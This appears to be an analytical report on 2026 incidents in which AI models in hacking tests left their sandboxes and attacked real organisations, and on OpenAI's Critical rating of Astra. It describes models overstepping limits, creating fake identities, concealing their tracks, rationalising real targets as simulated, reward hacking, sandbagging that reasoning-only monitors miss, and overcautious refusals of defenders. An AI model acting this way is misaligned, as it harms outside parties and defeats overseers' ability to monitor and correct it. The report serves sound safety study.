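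The July search also missed an incident. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search quickly, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. One showed a break-in from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

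The office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism seems fair, since Anthropic started looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure. It then published its findings within a week.

### How four models reacted to real targets

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the target |
|---|---|---|
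| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside system and read one person's personal information | Almost never considered that the system might be unrelated to the test |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
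| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained away the evidence that the internet was real |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into one company's system after its assigned target shut down | Eventually concluded that the company was real, and stopped |

In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, because the model was Anthropic's newest. Later experiments weakened that argument. Researchers replayed the run many times from the moment the model recognised the real company, allowing up to ten more actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. Anthropic does not know whether the chances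 are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, which reasoned early in its run that publishing the software on the real internet would be an unacceptable attack, but then decided that the internet was simulated. To test whether the model could have recognised that the internet was real, researchers showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

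The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, this time giving it stronger evidence that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of them, as often as before. It did stop publishing the software by its original route when it was told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

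Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%. An explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer instructions would therefore probably have prevented that incident, even with the connection open.

### From operational failure to alignment failure

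In July Anthropic argued that the incidents were mainly an operational failure, because it had told the models to attack something and given them false information about where they were. It said its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. It added that its models had kept to their assigned task and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what they did.

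This is a good explanation of how the models reached real systems, but not of why they continued once the evidence showed that the systems were real. On 31 August Anthropic wrote that the incidents also reflected two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. In September Anthropic admitted that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said it believed.

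Anthropic's monitoring had the same weakness. When the company tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it treated the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the research model only because that model wrote about the harm it was causing, so developers probably need to check a model's actions both with and without its reasoning.

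Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but one of its own decisions probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic chose the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable and its slightly worse alignment results were within the usual variation between training runs. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' weak warning signs.

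### The UK institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident on 28 July, when its network monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. They occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

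In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

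Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. The trouble began four days after OpenAI's disclosure, which had given AISI an obvious reason to check its own tests.

AISI also found mistakes in its instructions. In some runs, these made the task seem unsolvable within the intended limits. The mistakes probably encouraged the behaviour but do not fully explain it, because agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding live monitoring and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

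### One supplier, several companies

On 4 August, the day AISI published its account, OpenAI disclosed another incident in a test run by Irregular. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a misconfiguration had given models internet access. One model attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of the fictional target.

The next day, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Irregular had notified Meta of the incident, and Meta did not name the victim or say whether the model had exposed any data. Irregular told Reuters,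 in a story carried by The News, that the fault was the same one Anthropic had already disclosed.

Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts. In a letter dated 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for much of the missing information, including a time-stamped account and the isolation standards that Meta's testers were supposed to follow.

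Google took longer to go public. In May, Gemini broke into three companies during a test that Irregular ran. Google knew by July but confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to Willison, Google thought it did not need to disclose them because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. If that account is accurate, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7. But Google's decision shows how much the public record depends on what each company considers worth reporting.

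The companies shared a supplier, so their incidents are not independent evidence of how often developers get isolation wrong. They do show that one supplier's mistake can spread to customers that don't check the environment themselves.

The US company Frontier Security, an outside tester, made the Kimi K3 incident public on 6 August. It said the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had left a test environment developed by AISI and reached the internet, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and records no direct harm.

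*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a disagreement over how much the model and the test environment were each to blame. A company that controls access to its models can make testers isolate them properly, but Moonshot cannot, because Kimi K3's weights are public.

### New conditions for testing

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the day its review began. It later restarted them with a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the recorded incidents, but the company built them knowing what had happened in those incidents, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test.

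The company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the tasks it trains its models on, for several weeks. It then added a similar classifier to these environments, which it says it modified to avoid teaching models to evade it. By the end of August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier.

It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to accept new conditions. Four of them correspond closely to what had gone wrong:

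| Condition | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Verify the isolation before every evaluation | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | Two models lost their target partway through and went looking for others |
| State which targets and actions are allowed | None of the four prompts defined the limits of the exercise |
| Monitor each run live | Runs continued for 10 to 34 hours without anyone stopping them |

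Outside testers should also have the model try to escape from the sandbox before the test, under close supervision. Anthropic asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as telling a model not to use the internet. A model that is falsely told it has no internet access may treat the real internet as fake.

Verifying the isolation is probably the most valuable of these conditions, because it would have prevented all four incidents. Checking that tasks are solvable would have helped less, because in the two runs where the target disappeared, it had been there at the start. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It tried seven more times. A working way to give up might well have prevented that break-in. In replays where the research model could end the task without a penalty, it always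 did so soon after losing its target.

Stating the limits may also have less effect as a run goes on. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. The researchers added these reminders when the model was already attacking outside systems, so instructions at the start might work better. Still, an instruction given at the start of Mythos 5's run would have had to keep working for more than 1,800 actions.

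### Earlier repairs to training

Anthropic was already trying to stop its models from learning to cheat. In February 2026 it undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic restored a version from before the model learned these habits and changed the training environments.

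By spring, Anthropic's staff were creating training environments faster than the company could check them. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of runs. It tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

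The freeze fixed a lot, but Anthropic did not find every problem. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving flawed environments in training for longer. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. This rate is tiny, but a model goes through a great many episodes. Most of these cases came from computer tasks with faults that made the intended solution unavailable. The surroundings really were simulated, so the model may have learned a habit that would be dangerous outside training.

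### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

To find out what such faults could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own scoring and tried to get around safety monitoring, all to get a high score. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. The model had misbehaved less before this training.

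Anthropic later tested a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 from this research on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's production models never did.

The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to attack outside systems, but much weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents, because an ordinary training run contains a far smaller share of flawed environments. The tests also could not fully reproduce a real network, because another AI model made up the results of every action. Passing the Hugging Face simulation did not reliably show that a model was safe, since Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both passed it when they had already attacked real organisations.

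Anthropic built other simulations closer to its own incidents. One gave the model an exercise that it could solve only by going outside the stated limits, and another gave it a task that it could finish only by testing or breaking its sandbox:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
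| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasised that its newest models did much better than Mythos 5. They were also clearly less likely to leave the sandbox than older models. But they took severely harmful actions at least as often as Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks more like an unusually bad model than part of a steady trend. The rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newest models also took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

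Anthropic now runs these scenarios before releasing a model. Its earlier tests had not revealed behaviour this severe, partly because none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed evidence about whether the target was real.

### A higher estimate of the risk

In its 14 August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also disclosed a more powerful internal model, Model 2, which staff already used heavily but the company had no plans to release. If misaligned, a model used this way could do damage without being released.

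The estimate came before Anthropic had finished investigating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report covered the period up to 15 July, eight days before the review of the tests began. Anthropic's more worrying conclusions about Mythos 5 came in September.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

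METR is investigating the four incidents separately, with far more time and a much broader mandate than the researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents had. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

By September the known cases looked like a small part of the total. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These steps included escaping sandboxes, setting up message boards and trying to avoid monitors. The anonymous sources said most of the incidents so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

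The number includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in which it could not finish the task any other way. A developer that ran a million such tests would record 15,000 attempts at that rate, even if no model reached a real system. The total also depends on how many tests the companies run and how hard they look for attempts, so it can't show whether models are getting worse.

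Incidents that outsiders found are better evidence that the companies' own searches were incomplete. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis and that they had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation then checked its own sites and found unauthorised edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's review had been slower than the company would have liked.

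On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more activity by its own agents. The New York Times, as quoted by Willison, reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website and that officials processed none of them. These forms could count the same as a break-in in a total like the one Axios reported.

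## OpenAI's Astra: the first model rated Critical

In early August 2026, while OpenAI was still repairing its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in, its staff were testing Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. On the night of 6 August they concluded that Astra might have reached Critical, the highest level in the company's safety framework, and OpenAI announced this the next day. The company paused some of its own work on the model, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

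Anthropic had no written threshold for hacking when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI had published one a year earlier, with restrictions that would apply during a model's development.

### The rule OpenAI wrote in 2025

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems without human help.
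- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

A hardened target is a system with extra defences. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

Models rated Critical, one level above High, need safeguards "even during the development of the covered system", whether or not the company plans to release them. This makes sense for hacking, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do so from inside the company training it.

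OpenAI had not decided what the Critical safeguards would be. It wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified them, and that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap in the 2025 version at the time.

The 2025 version also made it easier to release a dangerous model. OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). It is unclear whether the old rule would have blocked Astra's release, because OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on a model with the safeguards in place. Under the new rule, OpenAI can release a model if the safeguards reduce the danger enough, and its leaders make the final decision.

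### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, based its warning on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

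On 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold. OpenAI was moving them into more secure environments one by one, starting with safety and alignment research. On 28 August it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it announced the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

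OpenAI released the model and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Ordinary users could have the model review their code for security problems, but not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, got access to its advanced hacking abilities first, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026). OpenAI would not name the companies. Other defenders could apply to the Daybreak Blue programme, which OpenAI planned to expand in phases.

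Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real) with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Safety therefore depends heavily on checking who the users are and protecting their accounts from theft. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The score is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. One is that the test gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, the chance of a perfect score would still be about 90%:

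(1 − 0.3^5)^41 ≈ 0.90

The other reason is that Astra's training data may have included information about the flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different old flaw from memory.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for. Astra could not have memorized those two, so they are much better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

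Other tests also showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to what OpenAI uses inside its own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware (run by Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long simulated attacks, solved at least once (run by Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

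The test in the second row is directly relevant to the rule about development, because some of the programs in it resemble those that run a model's code or filter its network traffic. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI does not rely on any single program of this kind to contain a model, but Astra could evidently get through some of the layers of containment.

In the expert-led assessments, OpenAI's security specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some common research tools. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the specialists then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an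 ordinary user's account.

These results are serious, but they do not clearly satisfy the first condition, which refers to "many" hardened systems, because OpenAI described only two successes. Irregular, the company whose test environments had been misconfigured earlier in the year, found that Astra could attack browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these limits to argue that Astra was only High. It chose the stricter rating, Critical, which suggests that it applied its threshold cautiously.

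### Refusals and monitoring

OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. It trained Astra to resist jailbreak attempts by malicious users. In a test of disallowed hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage somewhat, because OpenAI's attacking programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. To make the test fairer, the company took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. Even a refusal rate of 91.5% would not stop a determined person. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten prompts would give a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10).

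That is why OpenAI also uses classifiers, which can block an answer after the model has agreed to give it. The 91.5% figure does not account for them. Four outside companies attacked the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits, and the company added defences against them.

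OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra to catch harmful actions by the model itself. Automated monitors read Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can pause or end a task. The monitors run alongside the model, so Astra may do some damage before they react. For some requests made through OpenAI's API, they can raise an alert but cannot stop the task.

These protections also get in the way of defenders. In July, when Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models refused to help, and Hugging Face said it had to use an open Chinese model instead, Forlini reports. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

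### A decoy test built from the last incident

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would behave as the agents in the Hugging Face attack had. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test those agents had been trying to cheat on, and planted a second copy of the secret code in a nearby service outside the assignment. Getting the code from this decoy took real hacking but was easier than solving the task. A well-behaved model should leave the decoy alone, no matter how often it fails the assigned task.

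GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra never attacked them, solving 1.3% of the tasks legitimately and failing the rest. When OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test later in September, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 59.6% of cases and Astra again in none.

OpenAI wrote that it had not trained Astra on decoys like these, though it does generally penalise cheating during training. If so, Astra had learned something broader than how to pass this test. A result of zero does not rule out rare failures, and in an experiment like July's, even a 1% rate would mean 200 attackers among 20,000 agents.

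A bigger problem is that the decoys closely copy one incident. They cover two kinds of planted service in one kind of hacking exercise, and OpenAI acknowledged that this provides little evidence about other tasks. A model could learn to leave the test's own infrastructure alone and still attack an unrelated company that had something useful.

The UK AI Security Institute found a weakness of this sort before the release. It based its test on a different kind of incident, in which models had tried to get malicious code into public open-source projects, as Mythos 5 had in the institute's own evaluation. The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated the internet, so no real project was at risk. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60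 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it created fake identities to deceive developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in it. The institute does not know how much this influenced Astra's actions. The result is less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real. But Mythos 5 had also concluded that its surroundings were simulated, when they were real.

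Astra passed the test based on OpenAI's incident and did badly on the one based on an incident elsewhere. Developers should share such tests, but a larger collection would still cover only failures that have already happened. The institute's test existed only because a model had attacked real projects a few weeks earlier.

### Reasoning that monitors can trust less

Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which weakened one of the safeguards OpenAI was expanding. Its reasoning was shorter and left out more of the evidence a monitor needs. It was much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When the UK institute told models how to write their reasoning, Astra followed the instructions in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%.

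In one OpenAI experiment, researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this on its own. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better at detecting sabotage, because an attack on a server usually leaves obvious traces, while a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake.

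OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests showed that the model was better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 real programming tasks from OpenAI's staff, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. This argument is reasonable but partly circular, since those monitors judged the model by its reasoning. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could think. Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it did not state the limit.

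### Did the framework work?

There is a good case that OpenAI's safety procedure worked. OpenAI described the danger in 2025, tested for it, acted within a day of concluding that the danger could not be ruled out, and accepted delays to its most important product. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of its hacking skill. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause, and in August it argued that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

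But OpenAI had not finished the part of its framework that covered Critical models when it needed it, although it had expected to update the document by then. On 18 August it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing framework, and Axios reported that a rewrite was under way. With a major release waiting, OpenAI had to decide within the same few weeks both what the Critical safeguards were and whether Astra met them. It has kept the full report on those safeguards internal, partly because some details would help attackers. Outsiders can read a summary, but they cannot check Astra against a standard that OpenAI set in advance.

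OpenAI never clearly applied the strictest clause. Read literally, it required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards. In August OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet its new requirements, and said only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating, it considered the safeguards sufficient. This may have been sensible, since the work it allowed included safety research, but it also means the clause has not yet stopped a company from doing something it badly wanted to do.

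### The rule or the break-in?

The pause probably had more to do with the Hugging Face incident than with the framework. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks in response to the break-in. Earlier in the week that Astra was announced, Michael Dalton of OpenAI told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. A spokesperson later said Astra was released late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

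The Critical warning did add specific requirements. After 7 August, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools. The rules it had adopted after the break-in covered only training and testing. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and began requiring a version to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, at first with restrictions. This process resembles Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

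The framework alone probably would not have led OpenAI to do this much. Since April 2025 it had required protection against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI used a High model internally on a large scale. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, yet OpenAI ran it in July's hacking test without live monitoring. The test may not have counted as large-scale internal use, but then the rule did not cover the setting where the harm occurred. The framework had also suggested testing whether models could break simplified versions of OpenAI's own security controls. The test using software that resembles OpenAI's internal systems, in which Astra succeeded 10 times out of 22, is similar, yet OpenAI introduced it as new in September 2026.

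## Weaknesses in cryptography: telling governments first

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra concerned attacks on particular programs that their makers can repair. A finding three months later concerned the mathematics that such programs rely on. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies were testing unreleased models at the time, and both told the US government before the public. They have not said which algorithms are affected.

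The companies' own testers noticed the problem before release, so detection worked well. Deciding who should know was much harder, because withholding a model does not stop other people from making the same discovery.

### Why there is no quick patch

A software bug is usually a mistake in one program, which the program's maker can fix with an update, sometimes within days. A cryptographic algorithm is a published method that thousands of products share, and its security depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. If someone finds a faster way to do that, every product that uses RSA becomes weaker, even if its programmers made no mistakes. Engineers then have to replace the method itself, which takes years because both ends of every connection must support the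 new method and some old devices cannot be updated.

A replacement also does nothing for messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main code-breaking agency, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A rule associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows when this matters. Information is at risk if

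x + y > z

where x is the number of years it must stay secret, y is the number of years the replacement takes, and z is the number of years until someone has a usable attack. Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, the replacement takes 3, and a usable attack arrives in 8. An eavesdropper could then read the last records sent under the old method for five of the years in which they should have been secret.

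NIST, the US standards institute, has already published replacement algorithms. These "post-quantum" algorithms are designed to resist future quantum computers, which could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method of securing connections. According to the joint statement, the new standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

Cryptographers may call an algorithm broken long before anyone can use the attack. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve with an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps. The other two rows in this table are invented, since nobody has published the size of the new weaknesses:

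| Steps the attack needs | Time at a billion billion steps per second |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | About 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | About 14 days |

An attack that needed 2^100 steps would be a major discovery but not an immediate threat. It would become usable if one more improvement made it about a million times faster.

### What the companies and governments have confirmed

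The companies wrote that the weaknesses have always existed and do not immediately threaten the public. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret, so outsiders cannot work out how long the government knew before the public did. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only by staff, from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

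Both companies had expected to take several more years to switch to post-quantum standards. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

Three days before the joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said these findings did not present an "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a threat to a few carefully chosen targets. The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The same day, eight technology companies backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

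On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and said the threat would remain "the domain of national security".

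The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, at least three and a half years after the companies' own new target. If the British agency has seen the details, its decision suggests it does not expect a usable attack very soon. Whitehouse did insist that the deadline was not optional.

On 30 November, Anthropic had published separate papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a "messy and confusing" disclosure in which people mixed up these papers with the secret findings. The secret findings concern older algorithms, while the published papers concern theoretical weaknesses in two of the replacement algorithms, and outside cryptographers did not consider those weaknesses a threat. Anyone who confused the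 two could conclude that the replacements were failing too, and delay a switch that the government wanted them to make quickly.

### What the press has reported

Neither the companies nor the NSA has officially confirmed that research stopped. The claim comes from news reports with unnamed sources.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies and government officials began private talks in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government then asked them to pause this work. If the account is right, the pace surprised the companies as well as the officials.

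Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, whereas VandeHei wasn't sure that all of them had. One of the two sources said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. Google's work reportedly came to a near standstill in November.

The same people described rules the NSA has proposed to the companies. Researchers would need government security clearances for sensitive work, the agency would get a first look at significant findings, and companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause. OpenAI's chief executive,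 Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the government's role when he said on a podcast that it was right to decide "who sees what when".

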